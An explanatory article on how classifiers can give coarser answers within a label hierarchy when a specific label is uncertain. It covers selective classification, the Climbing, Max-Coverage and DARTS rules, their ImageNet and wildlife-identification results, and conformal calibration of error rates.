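# Giving a Coarser Answer When a Specific One Cannot Be Trusted

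## What does it mean to give a coarser answer?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as the breed of the dog in a photograph or the type of tumour in a scan. An ordinary classifier returns its most probable class even when that class is not very probable. To avoid such a guess, it can abstain, giving no answer, or it can give a coarser answer, which is implied by the specific answer but would be true in more cases. "Dog" is coarser than "Labrador", and "1879" is coarser than "14 March 1879". A coarser answer gives up detail for a better chance of being right, and abstention is the extreme case, which gives up all detail.

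*Hierarchical Selective Classification* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2024) illustrates the difference with a hypothetical brain scan. A model that distinguishes several benign and malignant tumours gives three malignant subtypes a probability of 0.33 each. If the system may answer only when its best class passes some higher threshold, say 0.5, it gives no answer. But the three probabilities add up to a 0.99 probability that the tumour is malignant, and a doctor who knew that would act at once, whatever the subtype. The system could have given that warning from the same model output if "malignant" had been a permitted answer.

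The case assumes that the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to an answer being right, is calibrated, meaning that answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. If the three figures of 0.33 are inflated, so is their sum of 0.99. The case is also constructed to be favourable, since all three candidates fall under one heading and the urgent decision depends on that heading. If the candidates had been a malignant subtype and a benign one, the narrowest answer covering both might have been "tumour", which is of little use to a doctor who ordered the scan because of a tumour.

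### Answering or abstaining

The system that returned nothing was doing selective classification, formerly called classification with a reject option: it answers when its confidence passes a threshold and otherwise abstains. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, applied statistical decision theory to machines that read printed characters blurred by wear and noise, and looked for the lowest error rate at a given rate of rejection. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, adopted the newer name and count that paper and Chow's 1970 follow-up among the earliest studies. To derive Chow's rule, let an error have a loss of 1 and an abstention a loss of *c*. Answering with a class of probability *p* has an expected loss of 1 − *p*, which is lower than *c* only when *p* is above 1 − *c*. *Regression with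 Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the rule for any number of classes. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through a two-class case in which *c* is 0.2, so the classifier answers only above 0.8, and it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. Often nobody can assign a loss to abstaining, but one can instead fix the error rate and answer as often as it allows, or fix how often the system must answer and minimise the errors. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that all three formulations lead to the same kind of strategy, a threshold on expected error with, at most, a random choice for inputs that fall exactly on it.

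Two numbers describe how such a system performs. Risk is the error rate among the answers it gives, and coverage is the share of inputs it answers. A classifier that sees 100 photographs, answers 80 and gets 4 of those wrong has a coverage of 0.8 and a risk of 5%. Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage, and it also lowers risk if wrong answers tend to have lower confidence scores. Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk–coverage curve. A smaller area under the curve is better. Franc and colleagues point out that this area is the expected risk if someone picks the required coverage at random.

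The curve runs from ordinary classification, which answers every input, to zero risk, which can require rejecting many inputs. El-Yaniv and Wiener showed that even with linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a flat boundary, a learner that must never err has to reject everything for some data distributions.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) separates two reasons for rejecting an input. The input may be ambiguous, meaning the model cannot tell the classes apart for inputs like it, or it may be novel, meaning it is too unlike anything in the training data. The brain scan is ambiguous. Coarser answers suit ambiguous inputs best, at least when the competing classes are closely related. When an input is novel, the model's probabilities are in doubt, even for broad classes.

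### Label hierarchies

To give a coarser answer, a classifier needs to know which classes lie inside which. A label hierarchy supplies this. It is a tree of classes in which each class lies inside a broader one, as Labrador lies inside dog and dog inside animal. The most specific classes are the leaves. The broader classes that contain a leaf are its ancestors, and the broadest of them, the root, contains everything and so conveys nothing. Many image collections come with a hierarchy ready-made. ImageNet, a large database of labelled photographs, takes its classes from WordNet, a lexical database that records which nouns name kinds of which others. Deng, Krause and colleagues (2012), in *Hedging Your Bets*, used three portions of it, the smallest with 57 leaves and 8 broader classes, the largest with 7,404 leaves and 3,043 broader classes. (The larger ones are not strictly trees, since a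 class there can have more than one parent.)

If a photograph shows a Labrador, "dog" and "animal" are both fully correct labels. An answer counts as correct when it is the true leaf or any of its ancestors. In a real example from Goren and colleagues, an image model's top choice was "golden retriever", with a confidence of 0.29, but this was wrong. Any threshold above 0.29 moved the answer up to an ancestor, which was correct. Deng and colleagues note that, under this definition, a classifier that labels every picture "entity" is never wrong. Accuracy therefore means little without a measure of how informative the answers are.

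The probability of a broader class is the sum of the probabilities of its leaves, because anything in the class belongs to exactly one of them. Coarser answers therefore take little computation, and an existing classifier that outputs leaf probabilities needs no new training to give them. The sum assumes that every input belongs to some leaf, but a photograph of a breed missing from the list belongs to none. Plaud, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2025), in *To Each Metric Its Decoding*, suggest giving the broader class an extra child for such cases, in effect "some other dog".

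It follows that probability can never fall on the way up the tree. Nobody can coherently be more confident that something is a dog than that it is an animal. Simply picking the most probable class is therefore useless, because it would always return the root. One of Deng and colleagues' baselines was a variant of this rule, with a separately trained classifier for each class except the root. They called it fundamentally flawed because, with accurate confidences, it would only ever return the classes just below the root.

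For example, suppose a classifier assigns probabilities for a photograph to the eight leaves of a small hierarchy. It gives Labrador 0.40, golden retriever 0.30 and husky 0.10, which add up to 0.80 for dog. It gives tabby 0.12 and Siamese 0.03, which add up to 0.15 for cat. Dog and cat together make 0.95 for animal, and three kinds of vehicle share the remaining 0.05.

| Answer | Leaves under it | Probability | Retained information |
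|---|---|---|---|
| Labrador | 1 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Cat | 2 | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| Dog | 3 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| Vehicle | 3 | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| Animal | 5 | 0.95 | 0.23 |
| Root | 8 | 1.00 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.75, a selective classifier abstains on this photograph because its best leaf reaches only 0.40. A classifier that can use the whole tree has three answers above the threshold: dog, animal and the root. Rules for choosing among them differ, but "dog" is the most specific.

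### How much detail an answer keeps

The last column of the table puts a number on that detail. Retained information is

1 − log(leaves under the answer) / log(all leaves).

Before any answer there are eight possibilities, and identifying one takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits, or three yes-or-no questions. The answer "dog" leaves three possibilities, or 1.58 bits of uncertainty. It therefore provides 1.42 of the 3 bits, for a score of 0.47. A leaf provides all 3 bits and scores 1, and the root provides none and scores 0.

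Goren and colleagues average this score over all of a classifier's answers and plot the average on the horizontal axis of the risk–coverage curve, in place of the share of inputs answered. If the tree has only a root and leaves, the average equals that share, so the ordinary curve is a special case. For one large image model tested on ImageNet, the risk was 0.13 when every answer was a leaf. At a threshold of 0.77, the risk was about two thirds lower, at 0.04, and the answers retained 0.8 of the information.

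Deng and colleagues measure detail in the same way, in bits, but count it only when the answer is correct, so a wrong "Siamese" gets no credit. Goren and colleagues give that answer an information score of 1 and include the mistake in the risk instead.

Both versions treat all leaves as equally likely beforehand, and both depend on how finely the classes are divided. Suppose the example listed thirty breeds of dog instead of three. "Dog" would then cover 30 leaves out of 35, and its retained information would drop from 0.47 to 0.04, though a reader would learn no less from the word than before. The measure works well for comparing classifiers on one hierarchy, but it is a poor guide to how useful an answer is, and scores from different hierarchies are not comparable.

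The literature uses "coverage" in two senses. In selective classification, it means the share of inputs answered or, with a hierarchy, the information retained. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) applies this sense to text, where coverage is the fraction of a response's information that survives editing. In conformal prediction, a method for producing sets of possible answers with a statistical guarantee, coverage is how often the set contains the truth. The two can move in opposite directions. Going from "Labrador" to "animal" in the example cuts coverage in the first sense from 1 to 0.23, while the chance that the answer contains the truth rises from 0.40 to 0.95. "Retained information" and "containment rate" are clearer names.

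### Coarser, hedged and listed answers

In everyday English, "hedging" can mean giving a coarser answer to avoid being wrong, such as "a dog" instead of "a Labrador", and Deng and colleagues use the word that way in their title. It can also mean giving the specific answer with less commitment, as in "probably a Labrador". If the animal turns out to be a husky, "a dog" is still true, but the claim that it was a Labrador is false, even though it was made tentatively.

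Linguists made this distinction long before language models existed. *Hedging*, a survey of the linguistic literature, describes a 1982 study of how physicians talk to one another, in which Prince, Frader and Bosk separated approximators from shields. Approximators change what would make the sentence true ("His feet were sort of blue"), while shields change only the speaker's commitment to it ("I think his feet were blue"). A coarser answer belongs with the approximators, although it names a definite broader class, whereas "sort of" only makes a boundary vague. The survey agrees with Skelton's criticism that the division is "sustainable only in the abstract", since speakers use both devices to make a statement easier to accept. That is a fair point about conversation, but it matters less when checking an answer against the facts, because the check depends only on what would make the answer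 true.

Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, explain the contrast between coarser and hedged answers in terms of possible worlds, the different ways things could be. A claim commits the speaker to the worlds in which it is true. A less precise claim commits the speaker to a larger set of worlds, and abstention commits the speaker to all of them, ruling nothing out. Their example of hedging is a model that answers "Possibly the largest city in the US is Los Angeles", which expresses doubt but still names the wrong city. Some methods keep the claim fixed on purpose. The rewriting prompt in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) instructs a model to add hedging words to a response while preserving its original meaning.

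Jiang and colleagues object that nobody knows exactly what number "likely" stands for, and that a program has no clear way to use a hedged claim. But a hedge does identify the most probable leaf, which a coarser answer leaves out. "A dog, possibly a Labrador" combines a coarser answer with a hedge. In the example, it fits the numbers better than "probably a Labrador", because at 0.40 the animal is more likely to be something else.

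A list of alternatives is closer to a coarser answer than a hedge is, because it widens the claim. "Labrador or golden retriever" has a probability of 0.70 and leaves two classes possible, so by the same count it retains 0.67 of the information, more than "dog" does. A list and a coarser answer differ in which groupings they allow. The eight leaves can form 255 different lists, including odd ones like "Labrador or tabby", while the tree offers 13 answers, each a class that people already have a word for. Prediction sets, the lists that conformal prediction produces, can use any of the 255. Goren and colleagues argue that restricting a classifier to the tree's groupings brings in knowledge about how the classes relate and makes the answer easier to interpret. But the tree sometimes has no class of the right size. Here, if a classifier has narrowed the photograph down to the two retrievers,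 the most specific class that covers both is "dog", which also includes the husky.

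## How does a classifier choose the level of its answer?

In the eight-leaf example, "dog" was the obvious choice because it was the most specific answer above the threshold. The choice is harder for other photographs, and researchers have proposed several rules for making it. Some use a minimum confidence for each answer, and others use a target for overall accuracy.

### Climbing and Max-Coverage

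Goren and colleagues propose a rule called Climbing. It starts at the most likely leaf and moves up one class at a time until it reaches a class whose probability is at least the threshold. With a threshold of 0.75, it starts at Labrador (0.40), moves up to dog (0.80) and stops. With a threshold of 0.90, it would continue to animal (0.95), and with 0.97, it would continue to the root.

Max-Coverage, an older rule, finds every class in the tree whose probability reaches the threshold and returns the one that retains the most information. On this photograph it gives the same answers as Climbing. If the threshold is above 0.5, the candidates always lie on a single path up the tree, because two classes that do not overlap cannot both have probabilities above 0.5. The two rules then disagree only when the most likely leaf falls outside the most specific candidate.

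Suppose a second photograph shows a tabby. The classifier gives 0.35 to tabby, 0 to Siamese, 0.25 to Labrador, 0.20 to golden retriever, 0.15 to husky, and 0.05 to the three vehicles combined. The totals are 0.60 for dog, 0.35 for cat and 0.95 for animal. At a threshold of 0.30, both rules correctly answer "tabby". If someone raises the threshold to 0.55 to get safer answers, tabby no longer passes. Max-Coverage then wrongly answers "dog", because dog is the most specific class that passes. Climbing moves up from tabby to cat, which also has only 0.35, and then to animal, so it correctly answers "animal".

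Under Climbing, raising the threshold never makes a right answer wrong, because every class above a correct class is also correct. Goren and colleagues call this property monotonicity in correctness. It makes thresholds easier to set, since each labelled photograph has a lowest threshold at which Climbing's answer is right, and the answer stays right at every higher threshold. Max-Coverage lacks this property, and its answer for the tabby photograph is right at thresholds up to 0.35, wrong from there to 0.60, and right again above that.

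Max-Coverage's answer, "dog", was wrong here but reasonable. If the probabilities are accurate, "dog" is right for 60% of photographs like this one and "tabby" for only 35%. Climbing avoided this error by giving a much vaguer answer, which retains 0.23 of the information, compared with 0.47 for "dog".

### DARTS

In Deng and colleagues' algorithm, Dual Accuracy Reward Trade-off Search (DARTS), the user sets a target for overall accuracy, such as 90%. The algorithm looks for the classifier that gives the most correct information while being right at least that often. A correct answer *v* earns a reward *r_v*, the number of bits it provides, and a wrong answer earns nothing.

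To bring accuracy into the same sum, DARTS adds a bonus λ to the reward for any correct answer, whatever its level. For an input *x* it returns

argmax_v (*r_v* + λ) *p*(*v*|*x*),

which means the class with the highest product of probability and increased reward. In effect λ is the price of an error, since a wrong answer forfeits the bonus. The bonus is the same for every class, so it matters most for broad classes, whose own rewards are small. The products for the first photograph show the answer moving up as λ grows:

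| Answer | Reward | Probability | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 | λ = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labrador | 3 | 0.40 | 1.20 | 1.60 | 3.20 | 7.20 |
| Dog | 1.42 | 0.80 | 1.13 | 1.93 | 5.13 | 13.13 |
| Animal | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 1.59 | 5.39 | 14.89 |
| Root | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 15.00 |
| DARTS returns | | | Labrador | Dog | Animal | Root |

The changes come at λ = 0.17, 3.25 and 12.9. On the tabby photograph, DARTS answers "tabby" up to λ = 0.68 and then switches directly to "animal", as Climbing does. This is partly luck, because if 0.02 of the probability moved from the tabby to the dogs, DARTS would return "dog" for any λ between about 0.39 and 0.71.

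The formula comes from the method of Lagrange multipliers, which turns a constraint into a term of the quantity to be maximised. Write *R* for a classifier's average reward, Φ for its accuracy and 1 − ε for the target. DARTS maximises *R* + λ(Φ − (1 − ε)), and the best classifier for a given λ is the argmax rule above. Raising λ never lowers the accuracy of that classifier and never raises its average reward, so a binary search can find the right value:

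1. Add up the leaf probabilities to get a probability for every class.
2. Try λ = 0. If the accuracy already meets the target, stop.
3. Otherwise compute an upper limit for λ, which is (largest reward × (1 − ε) − reward of the root) / ε. For the eight-leaf tree and a target of 90%, it is 3 × 0.9 / 0.1 = 27.
4. Try the midpoint, 13.5. If the accuracy is too low, continue in the upper half, and if it is higher than necessary, continue in the lower half. Repeat until the accuracy is just above the target.

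Deng and colleagues measured accuracy on images kept out of training. To allow for chance, they stopped when the lower end of a 95% confidence interval was close to the target. The search could fail if a tiny change in λ made the accuracy jump past the target. They proved that this cannot happen when the probabilities vary smoothly from image to image, without concentrating on any value other than 0 or 1. Under that condition, DARTS converges to an optimal solution, meaning that no other classifier with the required accuracy gives more correct information.

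DARTS sets no minimum confidence for any one answer. At λ = 0.1 it would call the first photograph a Labrador with a probability of only 0.40, because safer answers elsewhere bring the average accuracy up to the target. This suits someone who will use the answers in bulk, such as an ecologist counting animals, better than it suits a doctor with a single scan.

### Results on ImageNet

Deng and colleagues tested DARTS on their three portions of ImageNet. Their classifiers, which applied a separate linear model for each leaf to hand-designed image features, were weak by later standards. On the smallest portion, the ordinary classifier named the right leaf for only 39% of images.

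The first step up the tree did not reduce the amount of correct information. With λ at 0, DARTS was right for 58% of the images in that set, and it gave slightly more correct information than the ordinary classifier, 0.412 of the maximum against 0.391. On the 1,000-leaf set, accuracy rose from 41.5% to 70.5% and information from 0.415 to 0.423. Many of the leaf answers that DARTS replaced were wrong and had received no reward, so replacing them with a correct "dog" added information.

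DARTS gave less specific answers when it had to be more accurate. At 90% accuracy on the smallest set, it named a leaf for 27% of images and one of five everyday classes, such as dog or cat, for 49%. It gave about as much correct information as a classifier that always correctly names a class of 15 leaves. At the same accuracy on the 1,000-leaf set, 28% of the answers were leaves, 55% broader classes and 17% the root. On the largest set, the shares were 19%, 64% and 17%. DARTS beat the rival rules, including plain abstention and Max-Coverage, on all three sets.

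Goren and colleagues used far better classifiers, 1,115 publicly available models trained on ImageNet. For each model, they computed the area under the curve of risk against retained information. The table gives the average areas multiplied by 1,000, so 42.27 corresponds to an average risk of about 4.2% over all levels of detail.

| Rule | Without temperature scaling | With temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|
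| Plain abstention | 42.27 | 41.16 |
| Max-Coverage | 39.99 | 37.21 |
| Climbing | 39.24 | 36.51 |

Temperature scaling is a common way to improve calibration. It divides a model's raw scores by one number, fitted on labelled examples, before converting them to probabilities, which makes an overconfident model's probabilities less extreme. Goren and colleagues treat scaling as part of Climbing, and their main comparison applies it only to that rule. Climbing scores 36.51, against 39.99 for Max-Coverage and 42.27 for plain abstention, where lower is better. When Climbing and Max-Coverage are both scaled, Climbing leads by 0.70, so about four fifths of the apparent gap between them is due to scaling. The benefit of using the tree at all is more solid, at 11% to 13% over plain abstention when every rule uses scaled probabilities.

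For six models trained to recognise 10,000 species, the areas were 13.35 for plain abstention, 11.96 for Max-Coverage and 10.15 for Climbing. Goren and colleagues tried another rule, called Jumping, which takes the most likely class at each level, even if it is on a different branch from the class chosen at the level below. Jumping did better than plain abstention but worse than Max-Coverage and Climbing. The separate test of temperature scaling covers only the ImageNet models.

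These figures penalize every wrong answer equally. In another test, Goren and colleagues penalized more distant mistakes more heavily, so calling a Labrador a golden retriever carried a smaller penalty than calling it a snake. Climbing still performed best, but its advantage over plain abstention shrank from 15% to 5%, probably because many of the errors it prevents are confusions between similar classes, which carry only a small penalty in this test.

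They then compared DARTS with their own method, which sets a threshold from 5,000 labelled images and comes with a statistical guarantee. At a target accuracy of 99%, their method retained 0.40 of the information and DARTS 0.22. At 99.5%, the figures were 0.26 and 0.13. The two methods were close at lower targets, with 0.76 for theirs and 0.74 for DARTS at 95%, and 0.87 and 0.88 at 90%.

An algorithm with a proof of optimality can do worse in such a comparison because the proof assumes accurate probabilities. DARTS also maximises correct information, whereas Goren and colleagues' measure of retained information includes wrong answers. And DARTS often missed its accuracy target. With a 99% target, it missed by 0.63 percentage points on average, while the threshold method missed by 0.02. When only 1% of answers may be wrong, overshooting the target by that much loses a lot of detail. With a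 ResNet-152 model and a 95% target, DARTS returned the root for every image.

The choice of model mattered more than the choice of rule. Goren and colleagues compared pairs of models with the same architecture but different training. The largest improvement came from training a model on images paired with captions, a method called CLIP, and then adding a final layer trained on ImageNet's classes, which reduced the area by a median of 38%. Pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet reduced it by 19%, and distillation, in which a model learns to imitate another model's outputs, reduced it by 12%. Higher accuracy explains only part of this, because the larger version of ImageNet raised accuracy by just 2%. The CLIP result comes from 16 models, and CLIP models did much worse without that final layer. Training models to predict the narrowest class that two images share, which targets the hierarchy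 directly, reduced the area by only 3% to 5%.

In 2025, Plaud, Perez-Lebel and colleagues generalised Deng's approach, which is to decide how to score answers and then derive the rule with the highest expected score. Their work covers many scoring measures, and no single rule is best for all of them. In 2026, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv extended the approach from images to text.

### Learning to choose the level

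A classifier could also learn from examples when to be specific. In *Level Selector Network for Optimizing Accuracy-Specificity Trade-offs*, Iqbal and Gall (2019) trained a small neural network to choose the level. It takes the probabilities at every level of the tree and selects one level, and the classifier answers with the most likely class at that level.

Training requires a target level for each image, which Iqbal and Gall find without labelling levels by hand. They start at the leaves and move up until the most likely class on a level is correct. For the tabby photograph, the most likely leaf is correct, so the target is the leaf level. If the same probabilities had come from a photograph of a Labrador, "tabby" would be wrong and "dog" right, so the target would be one level up. An adjustable term in the training objective shifts the network's choices towards specific levels or broad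 ones. A user who wants a different balance has to train another network, whereas a threshold can be changed at any time.

Iqbal and Gall report better results than DARTS on Deng's smallest set, using Deng's probabilities. They also report that their network could reach full detail, while DARTS could not get past about 0.4 of the information. The second comparison looks unsound because the two measures differ. Deng and colleagues' maximum of 0.412 counted only correct answers, while Iqbal and Gall's formula counts all answers. About 42% of DARTS's answers at that point were wrong. None of these can have been the root, which is never wrong, so each carried some information. DARTS should therefore score above 0.412 on Iqbal and Gall's measure.

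Their other results are mixed. On the 1,000-leaf set, the network itself got stuck slightly below 0.6, which they attribute to the hierarchy's 19 levels and to errors in the leaf labels. It did better on Kinetics, a collection of ten-second video clips of 400 human actions, whose hierarchy has only three levels. It beat a simple threshold rule there, especially at accuracies between 0.7 and 0.9. For a clip of someone baking cookies, the top prediction was barbecuing, and the network moved up to "cooking". Replacing the underlying classifier made a larger difference. With a modern network in place of Deng's linear models, accuracy at full detail on the smallest set rose from about 0.4 to about 0.9.

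### Camera traps and iNaturalist

Coarser answers have come into everyday use in wildlife identification, because biologists already have an agreed hierarchy and many species are hard to tell apart in a photograph. Wildlife Insights is an online platform for images from camera traps, which take a picture when an animal moves in front of them. It used to show no result when its model was less than 65% confident of a species. Wildlife Insights (2020) announced that the site would instead move up the taxonomy to the first level where the summed confidence passed 65%. If the model gave a puma 0.40 and an ocelot 0.30, for example, the site could answer "cat family" at 0.70. With this change, users saw an empty result up to 40% less often.

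Google's *SpeciesNet*, the model behind the platform, combines this kind of step, called rollup in its documentation, with several others. A separate detector first looks for animals, people and vehicles, and the classifier then proposes five labels. If the user has given a location and the top species does not live there, the system moves up to a broader group that does. If the species score is too low, it moves up through genus, family, order and class until a score is high enough. If none is, it answers "animal" when the detector is reasonably confident and "unknown" otherwise. Google's documentation explains that a confident answer at a higher level is better than the risk of a wrong species.

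SpeciesNet has been open source since 2025 and now covers 2,498 categories. Birch and Morris (2026), in *Where wild things roam*, report that it names a species for 83% of animals and that 94.5% of those names are correct. So of every 100 animals, about 78 get the right species, between 4 and 5 get a wrong one, and 17 get a less specific label. Birch and Morris give no accuracy for those 17. A label like "mammal" may well be correct but still require someone to look at the picture again, so the labour saved depends on how specific these labels are.

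iNaturalist, a website where people post photographs of plants and animals and identify them together, shows a coarser answer and specific ones side by side. Its program lists likely species and, when it can, recommends a broader group above the list. In *Identification Tool Suggestions* (2017), a discussion on the site's forum, co-director Scott Loarie gave results from a test on 50,000 photographs. The top species was right 57% of the time. The program produced a broader recommendation for 77% of the photographs, and 93% of those recommendations were right. That means about 72% of all photographs got a correct recommendation and about 5% a wrong one, against 43% with a wrong top species. Loarie did not say how broad the recommendations were. He did explain that the site put them first to discourage people from simply accepting the top species, after a user had complained of strange species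 turning up in local projects.

Coarser answers can also make up for a weaker model. iNaturalist's *Vision Model Updates* (2019) describes a version compressed to run on a phone, which was less accurate than the website's version. The developers kept the error rate similar by having the phone version answer at a higher taxonomic level more often. In the same update, when a species had too few photographs for training, they assigned its photographs to its genus or family and had the model score that group directly. The model could then recognise the genus of a species it had never learned.

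### When the hierarchy does not fit

All these rules rely on the tree grouping easily confused classes together. If it does not, the probabilities of two lookalikes are combined only at a node near the root. A hoverfly looks like a wasp but belongs with the flies, so a classifier that splits most of its probability between the two may have to answer "insect". Suppose the eight leaves of the example were shuffled so that Labrador shared a parent with tabby and a truck that had a probability of 0.02. The parent's probability would be only 0.54, so at a threshold of 0.75 the classifier would have to move further up the tree.

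In *Making Better Mistakes*, Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues (2019) measured how far apart confused classes are in real hierarchies, using the height of the narrowest class that contains both the wrong answer and the true one. This is roughly how far Climbing must go from a wrong leaf to reach a correct answer. For a standard network, the average height was 6.97 on 608 ImageNet classes in a tree of height 13, and 2.43 on 1,010 species in an eight-level biological taxonomy. They also found that newer networks made fewer mistakes on ImageNet than older ones, but that their wrong answers were about as far from the truth. Better classifiers therefore need to give coarser answers less often, but those answers may need to be just as coarse.

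Training can bring a classifier's mistakes closer to the correct answer, but it can also make them more frequent. One of Bertinetto and colleagues' methods reduced the average distance of a mistake from 6.97 to 6.58, while the share of wrong leaves rose from 32% to 37%. When they shuffled the biological taxonomy and trained again, the mistakes were much more distant, as measured on the shuffled tree. A network trained on images evidently cannot adapt to an arbitrary grouping.

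A poor tree makes answers vaguer but not less reliable, because the probability of a class can be accurate even when its members have little in common. Goren and colleagues note that language models can generate a hierarchy where none exists, and Bertinetto and colleagues describe earlier systems that built one from the classes a classifier tends to confuse. Groups built from confused classes may have no name, though a list such as "hoverfly or wasp" is still useful. DARTS accepts any reward that is not negative, so a user can also give little or no reward to classes that nobody finds useful.

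Even a sound taxonomy can produce odd answers. In a forum thread titled *Don't suggest genus for monotypic genera (computer vision)*, iNaturalist users complained that the site recommended the genus *Sanguinaria*, which has only one species. The genus is no more likely to be right than the species, but a cautious user picks it, and someone else then has to add the species. One suggested fix was to recommend the species instead whenever its genus has no others. This is safe only where iNaturalist's list of species is complete, because a genus with one species in the database may have several in nature.

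### When the probabilities are wrong

Adding leaf probabilities also adds their errors. In the table of areas, the rules that use these sums gained more from better calibration. Temperature scaling improved Climbing by 2.7 points and Max-Coverage by 2.8, but plain abstention by only 1.1. In practice, the scores may not be probabilities at all. In *Identification Quality On iNaturalist*, a member of the site's team explained that the model's scores were mainly for ranking suggestions, and that the site did not display them because people would read them as confidence.

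A threshold can be useful even if the score it applies to is not a probability. If answers that score above 0.65 are right 90% of the time on labelled photographs, 0.65 is a good threshold for 90% accuracy. Both DARTS and Goren and colleagues' method use measured accuracy to choose their settings. Deng and colleagues also found that DARTS did equally well with two different ways of estimating the probabilities.

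That reply works for the average over all photographs, but an average can hide a species that the model is nearly always wrong to suggest. A user commenting on iNaturalist's *new computer vision model* gave the example of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, and guessed that more than nine in ten suggestions of it were mistaken. A single temperature or threshold applied to all species cannot correct an error specific to one of them. The user proposed that iNaturalist track how often people overturn its suggestions for each species, and suggest a broader group when they often do.

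## How can the error rate of a coarser answer be guaranteed?

A threshold that gave 90% accuracy on a few hundred labelled photographs may give 87% on the next few thousand, because part of the first result was luck. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and others began to develop in the late 1990s, sets the threshold to allow for this luck, and it works with any classifier, whether or not the classifier is accurate.

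### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction, the most widely used version, needs a calibration set of labelled examples that were not used in training. Suppose this set contains 19 photographs and the user accepts an error rate α of 0.1.

1. Score each photograph by how badly the classifier did on it. A simple score is 1 minus the probability of the true label. A Siamese cat to which the classifier gave 0.70 for "Siamese" scores 0.30.
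2. Sort the 19 scores from smallest to largest.
3. Find the score in position ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where *n* is the size of the calibration set and the brackets mean rounding up. Here 20 × 0.9 = 18, so it is the 18th smallest.
4. For a new photograph, compute the same score for every possible label, and return all labels that score no higher than this.

If the 18th score is 0.78, the prediction set for a new photograph contains every label with a probability of at least 0.22. The set contains Labrador (0.40) and golden retriever (0.30) for the first photograph in the running example, and tabby (0.35) and Labrador (0.25) for the tabby photograph.

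The guarantee comes from how the score of the new photograph's true label ranks when it is added to the other 19. If the 20 photographs are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places. The prediction set contains the true label exactly when the new score takes one of the first 18 places, which has a probability of 18/20, or 0.9. Ties between scores can only raise this probability.

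The argument does not require an accurate classifier. A poor classifier produces high scores on the calibration set, which lead to large prediction sets. With fewer than 9 calibration examples for α = 0.1, or 99 for α = 0.01, the position in step 3 is beyond the end of the list, so the prediction set must contain every label to keep the guarantee. The argument does require exchangeability, which fails if the classifier was trained on the calibration photographs, since it will do better on those than on new ones, or if the new photographs come from a different place.

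### One class instead of a list

A prediction set can be hard to use. For example, {Tabby, Labrador} has no common name more specific than "animal". *Hierarchical Conformal Classification* (den Hengst, Blin and colleagues, 2025) shows a photograph of a tape player whose plain prediction set has 80 labels, from "ashcan" to "wallet".

The easiest remedy is to replace the list with the narrowest class that covers all of it. The guarantee still holds because no label is removed, but the answer can become much vaguer. In den Hengst and colleagues' test on ImageNet with a 90% target, the plain sets contained 1.75 of the 1,000 labels on average, while the covering classes contained 115. The covering classes also included the true label 95% of the time, which is more often than the target required.

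Goren and colleagues avoid this by calibrating Climbing, their rule of moving up from the most likely leaf, directly. A calibration photograph's score is the lowest threshold at which Climbing's answer is right. If the tabby photograph does show a tabby, its score is 0. If it shows a husky, "tabby" and "cat" are both wrong, and Climbing moves up to "animal" only when the threshold exceeds 0.35, so the score is just above 0.35. The ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score becomes the threshold for new photographs. The argument about ranks still holds because raising the threshold never makes a right answer wrong, so Climbing is right about a new photograph whenever that photograph's own score is no higher than the threshold.

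So far, the 90% is an average over calibration sets as well as new photographs. Someone who has calibrated once will want to know how far that one threshold may be from the target. Let *C* be the accuracy it would have over an endless supply of new photographs. Goren and colleagues' theorem states that

P(|*C* − (1 − α)| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here ε is a margin on either side of the target, and δ is the chance of drawing a calibration set that puts *C* outside the margin. ε can be found from the known result that *C* follows a Beta distribution with parameters *n* + 1 − *l* and *l*, where *l* is (*n* + 1)α rounded down. For the 19 photographs, this is Beta(18, 2). Its mean is 0.9, but about one calibration set in twelve gives an accuracy below 80%. With 5,000 photographs, a 95% target and δ = 0.1, the margin is about 0.5 percentage points, and with 500 it is about 1.6. A user can fix any three of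 α, *n*, ε and δ and compute the fourth.

The margin extends both above and below the target, so roughly half of all calibration sets give an accuracy slightly below it. To be 90% certain of at least 95% accuracy, a user calibrating on 5,000 photographs should aim for about 95.4%.

In Goren and colleagues' comparison, the threshold method missed targets of 90% and above by only 0.02 percentage points, while DARTS missed them by 0.40 to 0.73. The 0.02 must be the error left after averaging over the 1,000 calibration sets they drew for each model, because the Beta distribution implies that a single set of 5,000 images typically misses a 95% target by about 0.25 points. Part of DARTS's error may be deliberate, since Deng and colleagues' version aims for a confidence interval that lies above the target. On the six species models, with calibration sets of 10,000, the threshold method missed a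 99% target by 0.01 points and retained 0.69 of the information, while DARTS missed it by 0.49 points and retained 0.39.

The threshold method missed lower accuracy targets by much more, by 2.19 points at 80% and 10.79 at 70%. The proof assumes that no two photographs have the same score, but every photograph whose most likely leaf is right has a score of 0. If a classifier names the right leaf 81% of the time, no threshold can bring its accuracy down to 70%. The guarantee's upper bound on accuracy therefore fails, but this does no harm, because the user gets fully specific answers that are more accurate than necessary.

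### Limiting the size of mistakes

These guarantees count every wrong answer equally. Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Conformal Risk Control*, limits the average of other losses too. *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints* (2024) sets out the two main conditions. The prediction sets must be nested, so that a more cautious setting always gives a set containing the previous one, and the loss must never rise as the set grows. If *B* is the largest possible loss and *R*(λ) is the average loss on the calibration set at setting λ, the method picks the least cautious λ for which

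(*n* / (*n* + 1)) *R*(λ) + *B* / (*n* + 1) ≤ α.

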